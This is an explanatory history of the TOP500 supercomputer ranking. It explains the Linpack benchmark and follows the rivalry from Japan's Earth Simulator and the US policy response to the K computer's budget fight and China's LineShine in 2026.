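# National supercomputing rivalry on the TOP500, from the Earth Simulator to Fugaku

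## How does the TOP500 choose the fastest computer, and who has held first place?

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest computers that their makers or owners submit, and has appeared every June and November since 1993. Its founders wanted statistics on the supercomputer market, but governments and the press came to treat first place as a sign of national standing. When a Chinese machine took the lead in June 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *China's LineShine Tops TOP500, Becomes World's Fastest Supercomputer* said the list was "viewed as a measure of national technological strength". Three Japanese machines have led it this century: the Earth Simulator from 2002, the K computer from 2011 and Fugaku from 2020.

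### Who compiles the list, and which machines are on it

The list began at the University of Mannheim in Germany, where researchers had published figures on the supercomputer market since the 1980s. Erich Strohmaier explains in *TOP500 List’s Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World’s Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture* that a supercomputer then meant a vector machine, a design described below, and that counting these machines gave a good picture of the market. By the early 1990s, companies were selling too many rival designs for that definition to work, so Strohmaier and Hans Meuer, a professor at Mannheim, decided to list the world's 500 most powerful systems, whatever their design. They chose 500 because their earlier surveys had found between 500 and 1,000 large vector systems.

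They ranked the machines by a measured result to exclude systems that did not work. Strohmaier expected to do this only once, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who had introduced the Linpack benchmark, joined the project and still collects the Linpack results.

A machine enters the list when a manufacturer or a computing centre submits it online, with details of its processors, memory, location and use. For the November 2026 edition, TOP500 required new entries to be submitted by 24 October and the machines to be installed by 1 November. The organisers compare the entries with other sources. They also draw a random sample and ask each supplier for direct contact with the site that runs the machine. They may check any Linpack result themselves and leave out any system at their discretion, and they disqualify machines whose main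 purpose is a high ranking.

Submission is voluntary, so first place goes to the fastest machine whose owner chose to report it. Some owners who take part reveal very little. The top ten that the Los Angeles Times (1997) printed in November 1997 listed the site of the second-place machine, a Cray, only as "U.S. government". The operators of Blue Waters, a large machine at the University of Illinois, declined to submit it because they thought the ranking a poor guide to useful work, and Chinese centres withheld their largest systems for several years before 2026. Many commercial machines are missing too. In 2024 Meta disclosed two clusters with 24,576 Nvidia H100 processors each but submitted neither, at a time when Microsoft's Eagle ranked third with 14,400 of the same processors.

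### Linpack, Rmax and Rpeak

Linpack was originally a package of programs for solving equations. Its 1979 manual had an appendix with running times on 23 computers, so users could estimate how long a problem of 100 equations would take. The Linpack benchmark grew out of that appendix, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it "in some sense, an accident".

The test is to solve *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, which mathematicians write as *Ax* = *b*. Here *A* is a square table of *n* × *n* known coefficients, *b* is a column of known numbers, and *x* is the column of unknowns. The system is "dense", meaning that few or none of the coefficients are zero. The calculation has two steps:

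1. The program splits *A* into two triangular tables, *L* and *U*, whose product is *A* with its rows reordered. The reordering, or "partial pivoting", keeps rounding errors small. This step takes about (2/3)*n*³ additions and multiplications.
2. The program finds *x* by substitution, first through *L* and then through *U*. This takes only on the order of *n*² operations.

The computer's speed is the number of operations divided by the running time:

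speed ≈ (2/3)*n*³ / *t*

With 10,000 equations the count is about 670 billion operations. A machine that finishes in 100 seconds therefore runs at 6.7 billion floating-point operations per second, or 6.7 gigaflop/s. (A teraflop/s is a trillion operations per second, a petaflop/s a thousand trillion and an exaflop/s a million trillion.)

Operators may tune the software and choose *n*, usually the largest problem that fits in memory. The best speed they reach is the machine's **Rmax**, which decides its rank. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require 64-bit arithmetic throughout and forbid shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the formula assumes and would inflate the calculated speed.

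**Rpeak** is a computer's theoretical maximum speed. Engineers calculate it, rather than measure it, by multiplying the number of processor cores by the clock rate and by the number of operations each core can complete per cycle. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the current list, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second. Its published peak of 2.736 exaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle.

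Linpack brings many machines fairly close to this limit because it needs a great deal of arithmetic for each number in memory. The problem with 10,000 equations has 100 million coefficients, so the computer performs some 6,700 operations per coefficient. Much scientific software does less arithmetic per number and falls further short of the limit. TOP500 therefore also publishes results for HPCG, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero and the computer repeatedly improves an approximate solution. On each pass, the computer does little more than one multiplication and one addition with a coefficient before it needs the next, so its speed depends mostly on how quickly the memory and the network deliver data.

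### The two leaders in November 2026

The first ten places did not change between June and November 2026, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever recorded. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, stayed first, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, stayed second. The peak speeds in the table below are from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), and the HPCG results are from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The table includes Fugaku for comparison.

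| Machine and Linpack rank | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rmax as share of Rpeak | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China (1) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, United States (2) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku, Japan (9) | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.0 | 3.6% |

El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak than LineShine, so a ranking by Rpeak would put it ahead. The choice of Rmax also decided first place in June 1994. TOP500 (1994) placed an American machine with a peak of 184 gigaflop/s above a Japanese one with a peak of 236 because the American machine did better on Linpack.

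Both leaders are much slower on HPCG than on Linpack. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data would run closer to LineShine's HPCG speed of 22 petaflop/s than to its Linpack speed of 2,198. Such a program would also gain less from the newest machines than the ranking suggests. Fugaku, an older machine, has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but 73 percent of its HPCG speed. Most scientific programs fall somewhere between the two benchmarks.

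LineShine is ahead of El Capitan by about a fifth on Linpack and by about a quarter on HPCG. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) gives the same HPCG results for November. But TOP500 (2026) put El Capitan first on HPL-MxP, with 16.7 exaflop/s, and LineShine fourth, with 7.92. This benchmark allows a computer to do much of the work with shorter, less precise numbers, as AI software does. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's TOP500 ranking did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

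Rmax thus measures one kind of arithmetic well but is a weak measure of scientific usefulness. The TOP500 organisers state that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. Benchmarks also don't show who may use a machine. The US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, so most climate scientists benefit little from its high HPCG score.

First place is also a poor measure of how much computing a country has. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the United States had 163 systems on the November list and China had 18. LineShine accounts for about 93 percent of those 18 systems' combined Linpack speed.

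### Vector processors and commodity machines

Supercomputer designers have long disagreed about whether to use a few powerful processors or many ordinary ones. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. This suits simulations of weather or airflow, which repeat the same arithmetic at every point of a grid. But few customers outside science and engineering need such chips, so their makers must recover the cost of designing them from a small number of sales.

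A commodity machine links thousands of mass-market processors. These chips are cheap and improve quickly because sales of ordinary computers pay for their development. But programmers have to divide each problem among the processors, which lose time exchanging data.

The top two computers of June 1994 used very different designs. The American Intel Paragon took first place at 143.4 gigaflop/s with 3,680 microprocessors, while Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel reached 124.0 gigaflop/s with 140 vector processors, each about 23 times as fast as one of the Paragon's.

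Over the following decade the market moved towards mass-produced chips. In 1993, Strohmaier notes, specialist companies such as Cray Research and Thinking Machines shared the market with the Japanese vector makers Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi. By 2003 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other makers of mainstream computers had largely replaced them, and Cray was the last American manufacturer of vector systems. NEC still built them, and its Earth Simulator renewed debate over whether the United States had been right to move away from vector designs.

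### The machines in first place

American machines have led 38 of the 68 lists, Japanese machines 17 and Chinese machines 13. No other country has held first place. This table shows each machine's speed when it took the lead.

| Lists led | Machine | Country | Rmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | United States | 59.7 gigaflop/s |
| Nov 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | 124.0 gigaflop/s |
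| Jun 1994 | Intel Paragon XP/S 140 | United States | 143.4 gigaflop/s |
| Nov 1994–Nov 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | 170 gigaflop/s |
| Jun 1996 | Hitachi SR2201 | Japan | 220.4 gigaflop/s |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | Japan | 368.2 gigaflop/s |
| Jun 1997–Jun 2000 | ASCI Red | United States | 1.07 teraflop/s |
| Nov 2000–Nov 2001 | ASCI White | United States | 4.9 teraflop/s |
| Jun 2002–Jun 2004 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 teraflop/s |
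| Nov 2004–Nov 2007 | BlueGene/L | United States | 70.7 teraflop/s |
| Jun 2008–Jun 2009 | Roadrunner | United States | 1.03 petaflop/s |
| Nov 2009–Jun 2010 | Jaguar | United States | 1.76 petaflop/s |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 petaflop/s |
| Jun–Nov 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.16 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 16.3 petaflop/s |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | United States | 17.6 petaflop/s |
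| Jun 2013–Nov 2015 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2016–Nov 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2018–Nov 2019 | Summit | United States | 122.3 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2020–Nov 2021 | Fugaku | Japan | 415.5 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2022–Jun 2024 | Frontier | United States | 1.10 exaflop/s |
| Nov 2024–Nov 2025 | El Capitan | United States | 1.74 exaflop/s |
| Jun 2026–Nov 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.20 exaflop/s |

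Owners often enlarge or retune a machine while it leads. BlueGene/L doubled in size between November 2004 and June 2005, and its speed rose from 70.7 to 136.8 teraflop/s. El Capitan's higher figure of 1.809 exaflop/s comes from a new measurement in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). The organisers have published two speeds for the Hitachi SR2201. The table uses the speed from the June 1997 list, but their later history of the ranking gives 232.4 gigaflop/s.

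### Japan's leads in the 1990s

Japanese machines led six of the first eight lists. Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory developed the Numerical Wind Tunnel with Fujitsu to simulate the flow of air and other fluids. CP-PACS, at the University of Tsukuba, was used for computational physics. Its planners started work in 1991 and won government approval in the spring of 1992, a year before the first TOP500 appeared, so the ranking cannot have been their motive. An American machine regained the lead in June 1997, but Japanese machines still held second, third and fourth place (TOP500, 1997).

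There is little sign that these leads caused the kind of alarm abroad that arose in 2002, but the evidence is thin. TOP500's history of first-place machines describes the first six lists as a "see-saw battle" between the United States and Japan and mentions no political reaction. However, it consists of short technical profiles, which could easily have left out such a reaction.

The Numerical Wind Tunnel was about twice as fast as the CM-5 it displaced and lost first place within months, whereas the Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as the previous leader and held first place for two and a half years.

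Defence funding, as well as the ranking, contributed to the American recovery in 1997. ASCI Red was the first product of the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme focused on defence applications. TOP500 credits the programme's funding with laying the foundation for American dominance in the following years.

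## Why did Japan's Earth Simulator alarm the United States in 2002?

When the Earth Simulator took first place in June 2002, it was almost five times as fast as the best American computer. It used vector processors, which most American manufacturers had stopped making, and it ran climate models and similar programs far more efficiently than American machines did. Five years earlier, a US government agency had stopped an American climate centre from buying vector machines from NEC, which built the Earth Simulator. Officials and members of Congress responded to the Earth Simulator with new plans and some new money. An IBM machine retook first place for the United States in 2004, but IBM had started developing it before the Earth Simulator ran.

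### How the machine worked

The Japanese government began the Earth Simulator project in 1997 to predict global environmental change and study earthquakes. NEC built the machine in Yokohama, and it started work at the end of February 2002. Its cost is uncertain. *Japanese Computer Is World's Fastest, as U.S. Falls Back* (Markoff, 2002), a New York Times report, attributes a figure of $350 million to $400 million to the head of NEC's American supercomputer business. TOP500 gives 60 billion yen, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history of its own computers gives $600 million.

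The machine had 640 units called nodes, as Habata, Yokokawa and Kitawaki, in *The Earth Simulator System*, explain. Each node held eight vector processors that shared one memory, and each processor could perform 8 billion operations per second. The theoretical peak was therefore:

640 nodes × 8 processors × 8 gigaflop/s = 40,960 gigaflop/s, or 40.96 teraflop/s

The machine reached 35.86 teraflop/s on Linpack, or 87.5 percent of that peak. The previous leader, ASCI White at Livermore, had reached 7.23 teraflop/s. *It's a Sign, Not a Race*, a talk Dongarra gave to DOE advisers in 2002, reports that the Linpack run solved 1,041,216 equations in 5.8 hours. This matches the formula (2/3)*n*³, which gives about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations for a problem of that size, or 5.8 hours of work at 35.86 teraflop/s.

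The Japanese developers chose vector processors after measuring an existing climate model's performance on vector machines and on machines with commodity processors. The model ran at about 30 percent of peak speed on the vector machines, compared with 1 to 7 percent on the others.

Much of the difference came from memory. Each of NEC's processors could fetch 4 billion numbers per second, or one for every two operations at full speed. In an IBM system that Dongarra used for comparison, 16 processors shared a connection that delivered 1.5 billion numbers per second, or one for every 55 operations. Slow memory slows a climate model far more than it slows Linpack. The Earth Simulator also had a single huge switch connecting all its nodes, so data could travel between any two without passing through others.

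The Earth Simulator ran an atmospheric model at 26.58 teraflop/s, 64.9 percent of its peak speed. This was a favourable case, because the project's own scientists had developed the model. *Supercomputing* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing, reports that typical scientific programs used 5 to 10 percent of peak speed on American supercomputers, while most could use 30 to 50 percent on the Earth Simulator.

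These percentages imply a much larger gap than Linpack does. ASCI White had a peak of 12.3 teraflop/s, so a typical program would have run on it at about 0.6 to 1.2 teraflop/s. The same calculation gives 12 to 20 teraflop/s for the Earth Simulator, 10 to 33 times as fast.

### The dispute over NEC's machines

American scientists had been trying to obtain NEC's vector machines for years. In 1987 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was ready to lease one, but the US Commerce Department pressed it to cancel, according to the American Institute of Physics. The department suspected NEC of "dumping", or selling at an unfairly low price to win business.

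A larger dispute began in 1996, when the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado chose four NEC SX-4 computers for climate modelling. Nextgov's *Cray alleges dumping following $35M award to NEC* (1996) put the award at $35 million. Cray Research, the only American maker of vector supercomputers, lost the competition and filed a dumping complaint in July. It alleged that the deal would cost NEC $65 million, according to Nextgov's *Commerce to probe dumping claims; NSF pact put on hold* (1996).

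NEC denied the charge. The American company that had offered the NEC machines to the centre pointed to a NASA test in which the SX-4 gave three times as much performance for the money as Cray's T90. The centre's director, Bob Serafin, also denied the charge. The centre had fixed the price and set only a minimum performance, so bidders competed to offer the most computing for that price.

The Commerce Department ruled against NEC on 20 August 1997. Nine days later the National Science Foundation, which funded the centre, refused to approve the purchase. The House committee's staff later wrote that Congress had blocked the sale, but the foundation director's announcement, *Press Statement* (Lane, 1997), shows that the foundation formally refused it.

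In October the department set duties of 454 percent on NEC's vector supercomputers and 173.08 percent on Fujitsu's, according to the Federal Register (1997). At NEC's rate, the duty on $35 million of equipment would have been about $159 million.

The duties also required a finding that the imports harmed American industry or threatened to. NEC and Fujitsu argued that vector machines competed with every other kind of supercomputer, so Cray was only one part of a much larger industry. In *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997), the U.S. International Trade Commission disagreed, finding that some programs ran much faster on vector machines and took a great deal of work to rewrite for other computers. The commissioners thus accepted that some American users had no good substitute for vector machines, and their ruling helped to keep Japanese ones out.

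The commissioners found that the imports threatened to harm the American industry but were not yet harming it. *NEC Corp. v. United States* (1999), in which the U.S. Court of International Trade upheld the decision, lists other causes of the industry's troubles: falling government spending on vector computers, competition from other designs, and Cray's financial restructuring.

The duties ended before the Earth Simulator ran. The Commerce Department revoked them in May 2001 at Cray's own request (La Rocque and Odessey, 2001, *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers*). Cray had agreed earlier that year to market NEC's machines in the United States, but it had announced no sales by April 2002.

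### "Computenik"

Dongarra reported the Earth Simulator's speed on 19 April 2002, and the New York Times published the news the next day. "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands," he told the newspaper, comparing the machine to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans in 1957. Thomas Sterling, a supercomputer designer at the California Institute of Technology, said the Japanese were "blowing us out of the water".

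The Earth Simulator's developers had presented performance estimates at a European weather-forecasting workshop, which published them in 1998. The size of the machine's lead was still a shock, because most American engineers thought they were comfortably ahead. Markoff calculated that it matched the 20 fastest American computers combined.

Japan had built its largest computer for climate and earthquake research, while the leading American machines simulated nuclear weapons. ASCI White did classified work, so most climate scientists could not use it. Researchers from the Colorado centre that had failed to get its NEC computers now planned to adapt their climate programs to run on the Earth Simulator in Yokohama.

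The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds civilian research, took up this complaint in *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation*. Its officials wrote that the United States had already lost the lead in climate science, and that the Earth Simulator would put American scientists at a "10 to 100-fold disadvantage". They expected Japan to attract the best researchers to the machine and then repeat this success in other fields. They proposed an investment programme to overtake the Earth Simulator within five years.

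The lower end of the DOE's range agrees with the House committee's efficiency figures. The upper end is harder to support because, by those figures, the Earth Simulator was at most about 33 times ahead of ASCI White, though civilian scientists generally used slower computers than ASCI White. The range was the office's own estimate for climate programs, and the office had a reason to stress the danger. It was arguing for a larger role and said it had met only a third of its computing needs even before its latest research program.

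Dongarra was more measured in his October 2002 talk to the DOE's advisers. He described the NEC processor as the result of steady development, "not revolutionary". NEC had needed 148 chips to build a processor in 1995 and now needed one. He also called the Earth Simulator expensive and estimated its electricity bill at $6 million a year.

Vector processors did not suit every problem. Dongarra compared the SX-6, NEC's commercial version of the processor, with an Intel Pentium 4. When solving 1,000 equations, the NEC processor was more than three times as fast, at 7.58 gigaflop/s against 2.36. When solving 100 equations, which have shorter rows of numbers, the Pentium was slightly faster, at 1.19 gigaflop/s against 1.16. Dongarra concluded that the country needed several kinds of computer.

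His main complaint was about American planning. A panel had called in 1982 for research on supercomputers beyond what the commercial market would produce, and he thought the government had still not done enough. He wanted a ten-year plan instead of projects whose focus changed every year. He also asked whether officials were relabelling SciDAC, an existing DOE programme for scientific software, as a response to the Earth Simulator.

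The House Committee on Science held its hearing, "Supercomputing: Is the U.S. on the Right Path?", on 16 July 2003. Its staff asked whether the country could meet its scientific and defence needs with computers designed for the mass market. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said "we are not at a point of crisis". Americans still made and used most of the world's supercomputers, he said, but the government had to make decisions soon to keep it that way.

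### What the government did

By the time of the hearing, the White House had set up the High End Computing Revitalization Task Force to draw up a common plan for the agencies that bought supercomputers or funded research on them. The plan would shape their budget requests from the 2005 fiscal year. The task force published the *Federal Plan for High-End Computing* on 10 May 2004.

On 8 July 2003, in an early step of the budget process, a House subcommittee proposed $213.5 million for the DOE science office's computing research, $46 million more than the year before and $40 million more than the administration had requested. The Earth Simulator probably influenced the proposal, since the House committee's staff wrote that the machine had led to "serious self-evaluation" at the DOE and a renewed commitment to supercomputing.

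Boehlert was more explicit at a second hearing on 13 May 2004, where he called the Earth Simulator "a wake-up call" and said the United States had perhaps relied too heavily on commercial designs, according to *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on U.S. Leadership in Supercomputing* (2004). The committee was considering a bill to revise the government-wide supercomputing programme that Congress had created in 1991.

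A separate bill, the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, became law on 30 November 2004. It directed the department to research advanced computers and to build "leadership" systems that scientists from universities and industry could apply to use. The Act authorised $50 million for 2005, $55 million for 2006 and $60 million for 2007, but Congress still had to appropriate the money.

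The DOE had already chosen Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to develop such a facility in May 2004, with an initial $25 million in funding. Oak Ridge later housed four machines that led the TOP500: Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier. The facility addressed the complaint of 2002 more directly than a faster weapons computer would have, because it gave civilian scientists access to the largest machines.

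There is less reason to think the Earth Simulator led to DARPA's High Productivity Computing Systems programme. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, chose Cray, IBM and Sun Microsystems for the second phase in July 2003 and wanted a new generation of computers by 2009 or 2010. But Dongarra had listed the programme among existing efforts in October 2002, and the House committee's staff did not link it to the Japanese machine.

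*Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a National Research Council study of American supercomputing, found the new measures inadequate. It too called the Earth Simulator a wake-up call, but it placed less importance on a Japanese computer having led the ranking. It argued that a foreign machine that did some calculations faster did not necessarily endanger American security, and that the United States could have built an equally capable one with a similar investment.

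The committee worried that the United States might lose the ability to build such machines. Too few customers needed specialised processors to support their makers, and two of the three Japanese manufacturers had already stopped producing them. The committee feared that NEC might follow, which would make the Earth Simulator a one-off. It therefore recommended steady government support for several American suppliers, and about $140 million a year for research projects to build and test new technology. It also concluded that restrictions on importing supercomputers had not helped the American industry.

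### Was Blue Gene/L a response?

The Earth Simulator led five lists before IBM's BlueGene/L replaced it in November 2004, at 70.72 teraflop/s. A partly built BlueGene/L had already reached 36.01 teraflop/s in an IBM factory, just ahead of the Earth Simulator's 35.86. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham then said, shortly before the November list, that the United States had retaken the lead, as he had forecast that July, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab's new BlueGene/L re-establishes U.S. dominance in supercomputers*.

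The design of BlueGene/L was under way before the Earth Simulator ran, so the machine was not a response to it. The wider Blue Gene project began in the last months of 1999, according to Moreira's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer*, and IBM announced it that December as a plan to build a computer for the life sciences. IBM (2005) also dated to 1999 its researchers' proposal to Livermore for a more general machine with 65,536 nodes. That date comes from a presentation given six years later, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *IBM, Lab to work on new design for Blue Gene* (2001), a staff newspaper report of 16 November 2001, announced at the time that the two organisations would design BlueGene/L together. They expected it to run at about 200 teraflop/s, roughly five times the Earth Simulator's eventual peak.

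The apparent rise in BlueGene/L's planned speed after the Earth Simulator's debut is weak evidence that IBM enlarged the machine to beat Japan. In September 2002, *An Overview of The BlueGene/L Supercomputer* (Adiga, Almasi and colleagues, 2002) gave a target of 360 teraflop/s, but this figure counted both processors in each node. Many programs would need one of the two to handle communication, and for those the target was 180 teraflop/s, close to the figure announced in 2001.

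In November 2002, after the Earth Simulator began operating, Abraham announced that IBM would build two computers for Livermore, BlueGene/L and Purple, for a total of $290 million, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002). He made the announcement at the annual supercomputing conference, which no cabinet member had attended before. The Earth Simulator may have been one reason he attended, and it may have made the purchase easier to defend. But the stated purpose of both machines was to help maintain nuclear weapons without underground tests, the ASCI programme's aim since the 1990s.

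IBM took the opposite approach to the Earth Simulator with BlueGene/L, using tens of thousands of small, fairly slow processors adapted from a standard design. Slower processors waste fewer cycles waiting for memory and use less power, so engineers could pack 1,024 nodes into one cabinet. Around the time of the November list, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that BlueGene/L used 216 kilowatts, compared with 6,000 for the Earth Simulator, and took up about a hundredth of the floor space.

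The new leader showed that the United States could regain first place without returning to vector processors, but its Linpack speed was not evidence that American climate scientists had caught up.

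## Why did Japan nearly cancel the K computer, and what did its first place change?

In November 2009 a Japanese budget panel recommended cutting almost all of the K computer's funding for the next year. Its members questioned whether Japan needed the world's fastest machine and what taxpayers would gain from it. Scientists protested, and within six weeks the government restored about 85 percent of the sum requested, with a later deadline and a plan to serve more users. K took first place in June 2011 and kept it for a year. The ranking helped K's defenders in Japan, though some lawmakers still sought cuts. K had little visible effect on American policy, because China's Tianhe-1A had already prompted calls for faster American computers after taking first place in November 2010.

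### The plan to return to first place

The Earth Simulator fell quickly down the list after 2004. By May 2009 it ranked 73rd and was only the fifth-fastest computer in Japan, according to Semiconductor Digest (2009). Japanese manufacturers also declined, from well over 100 supercomputers at their peak in the early 1990s to a combined eight of the top 500 for Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi in November 2009, according to *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*, a Reuters report in International Business Times.

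In March 2006 the Japanese government named supercomputing a key national technology, alongside space rockets and fast breeder reactors. RIKEN, a state-backed research institute, began the K computer project that year. The Cabinet Office's *最先端・高性能汎用スーパーコンピュータの開発利用のプロジェクト目標* lists the project's goals from March 2007, which included reaching 10 petaflop/s on Linpack and taking first place in the June 2011 TOP500. The ranking was therefore an official aim four years before K led it. RIKEN also had to produce simulation software for nanotechnology and the life sciences, and to share the machine with universities over a network.

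The first plan would have cost 115.4 billion yen and combined two kinds of processor. Fujitsu would build a 10-petaflop/s part from scalar processors, the ordinary kind, which work on one number at a time. NEC and Hitachi would add a 3-petaflop/s vector part. Officials expected the scalar part to suit problems that divide into small pieces, such as working out the structure of tiny electronic devices.

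NEC and Hitachi withdrew from the project in May 2009, citing financial reasons. Each would have had to contribute more than 10 billion yen, and NEC had lost nearly 300 billion yen the previous year. A review group had already concluded in April that RIKEN would struggle to reach its goals as American development accelerated, and that the combined machine was not fast enough, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *事後評価票* (2013), an official evaluation of the finished project. The group asked RIKEN to reconsider the design, and NEC announced its withdrawal while RIKEN was doing so.

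RIKEN then chose a machine with only scalar processors, giving up the vector processors that officials thought were better for atmospheric models, the field in which the Earth Simulator had excelled. RIKEN helped scientists adapt programs written for vector machines, and Fujitsu built some vector-like features into its processor.

The redesign made the project more expensive, as figures from Japan's Cabinet Office show:

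| Date of plan | Total cost (billion yen) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2009 review | 115.4 | |
| October 2009 | 123.1 | Dropping the vector part saved 12.4; faster manufacture added 11 and a better internal network 9 |
| December 2009 | 112.1 | The government cancelled the 11 for faster manufacture |
| December 2011 | 111.1 | Smaller savings |

When the budget panel met, the ministry was asking for 11 billion yen for extra production equipment, so that the K computer could reach 10 petaflop/s in November 2011 instead of June 2012 and take first place.

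### The budget screening

The Democratic Party of Japan won the August 2009 election after promising child allowances and free high-school education. The free schooling alone would cost MEXT, the ministry for education and science, about 390 billion yen a year, according to Physics Today's *Cuts to science budget moderated in Japan* (2010). To find savings, the new government set up the Government Revitalization Unit, which Prime Minister Yukio Hatoyama chaired. Its working groups examined more than 400 programmes at public hearings.

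The supercomputer's turn came on 13 November. MEXT had requested 26.76 billion yen for the 2010 fiscal year. The project had already cost 54.5 billion yen and would probably need another 70 billion. Renho, a member of parliament, asked the ministry's officials why Japan had to aim for first place and "what's wrong with being the world's No. 2?" (The Japan Times, *Why do we have to aim for the world's No. 1*, 2012). Some later reports call her a minister, but she became one only in 2010 (insideHPC, *Japanese minister looks for cuts, HPC not spared*, 2010).

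The panel decided in about an hour, according to Computerwoche's *Japan may put brakes on fastest supercomputer project*. It recommended cutting the project's funding as close to zero as possible, which amounted to a freeze.

Politicians began to retreat two days later, when Naoto Kan, the deputy prime minister, said on television that the government would review the recommendation and that politicians would make the final decision. Yukio Edano, who chaired the screening sessions, blamed the ministry for failing to explain what the computer could achieve. He said he would not mind restoring the money if the ministry gave convincing reasons.

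Four Nobel laureates attacked the cuts at a joint press conference in late November. Ryoji Noyori, a chemistry laureate and RIKEN's president, asked whether the panel's members were "ready to face the judgement of history", according to AFP's *Japan scientists attack govt research cut plans* (2009). The heads of some 20 scientific societies held another press conference on 4 December. MEXT received more than 150,000 e-mails within a month, though these concerned the whole science budget.

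The budget proposal of 25 December gave the project 22.78 billion yen, 20 percent more than the year before. Physics Today described this as less than half of the request, but it was about 85 percent according to official figures. The magazine said the cuts to science were probably milder because of the protests and MEXT's bargaining with the finance ministry. The laureates can't have caused the whole reversal, since Kan had promised a review before their press conference, but scientists had begun to complain by then.

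### The arguments for and against aiming for first place

The panel mainly questioned why the computer had to be the world's fastest and how it would help people in their daily lives. One member told the hearing that Japan would "not become second-rate just because we don't have this". Others compared the project to the old naval faith in ever bigger battleships and guns, according to the Cabinet Office's *次世代スーパーコンピュータ計画の変更について* (2010), which lists the panel's comments beside the ministry's replies. These members wanted a new national strategy for supercomputing. The loss of NEC and Hitachi also appears to have counted against the project.

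The scientists replied that research rewards whoever is first. "If you're satisfied with second place, you can end up in 30th place," said Toshihide Maskawa, a physics laureate. A group of computing researchers expanded on this argument on 1 December in the Information Processing Society of Japan's *行政刷新会議事業仕分け対象事業「次世代スーパーコンピューティング技術の推進」に関する声明*. They wrote that the second team to make a discovery gains nothing, so scientists who depend on computers need the best ones. They also warned that Japanese hardware makers might never catch up after a year's pause, and that relying on foreign suppliers for such an important tool was risky.

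The researchers conceded that holding first place should not be the overriding goal, and wrote that what mattered was the effort to reach it. They also accepted some of the panel's criticisms and agreed that Japan should consider carefully which components to develop itself.

Their case supports building a very fast computer better than it supports ranking first. A scientist whose computer is slightly slower than a rival's can still make a discovery first with a better program or idea. But the panel's remedy did not follow from its question. If the panel objected to paying for first place, the government could have removed the 11 billion yen for faster manufacture and kept the rest, as it did in the December compromise.

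### What the government asked for in return

Under the revised plan, RIKEN had until June 2012 to reach 10 petaflop/s. MEXT also promised to consider users' needs before those of the computer's builders. It would link K to the supercomputers of universities and research institutes in a shared network, the High-Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI). A consortium of computing centres and users would lead the work.

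MEXT estimated that the number of users would rise from 1,000 to 20,000. This overstates the gain, because the two figures count different groups. The 1,000 were researchers developing programs for the new machine, while the 20,000 were all registered users of Japan's main supercomputers, most of whom already had access to a machine. Sharing was already among the goals of 2007, but the screening made it more prominent and gave users a formal role.

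### K's results

K led the June 2011 list at 8.162 petaflop/s while Fujitsu and RIKEN were still assembling it. It was more than three times as fast as the second-place Tianhe-1A and faster than the next five machines combined. Unlike many large computers of the time, it had no graphics processors to speed up its arithmetic. Even so, it performed 825 million operations per second per watt, against a list average of 248 million, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011).

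The full machine had 88,128 processors, each able to perform 128 billion operations per second. Its theoretical peak was therefore:

88,128 processors × 128 gigaflop/s = 11.28 petaflop/s

In November it reached 10.51 petaflop/s, or 93.2 percent of that peak, according to RIKEN's *K computer Takes Consecutive No. 1 in World Ranking* (2011). The Linpack run lasted more than 29 hours. Linpack takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations to solve *n* equations, so a run of that speed and length implies nearly 12 million equations, compared with about one million for the Earth Simulator. A run this long also tests reliability, because a serious fault in any processor could spoil it.

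K did well on broader tests too. In November 2011 it came first in all four categories of the HPC Challenge awards, which test memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Researchers using it won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for scientific computing, in both 2011 and 2012. However, some of the government's evaluators thought it was expensive and used a lot of power for its speed compared with the newest foreign machines.

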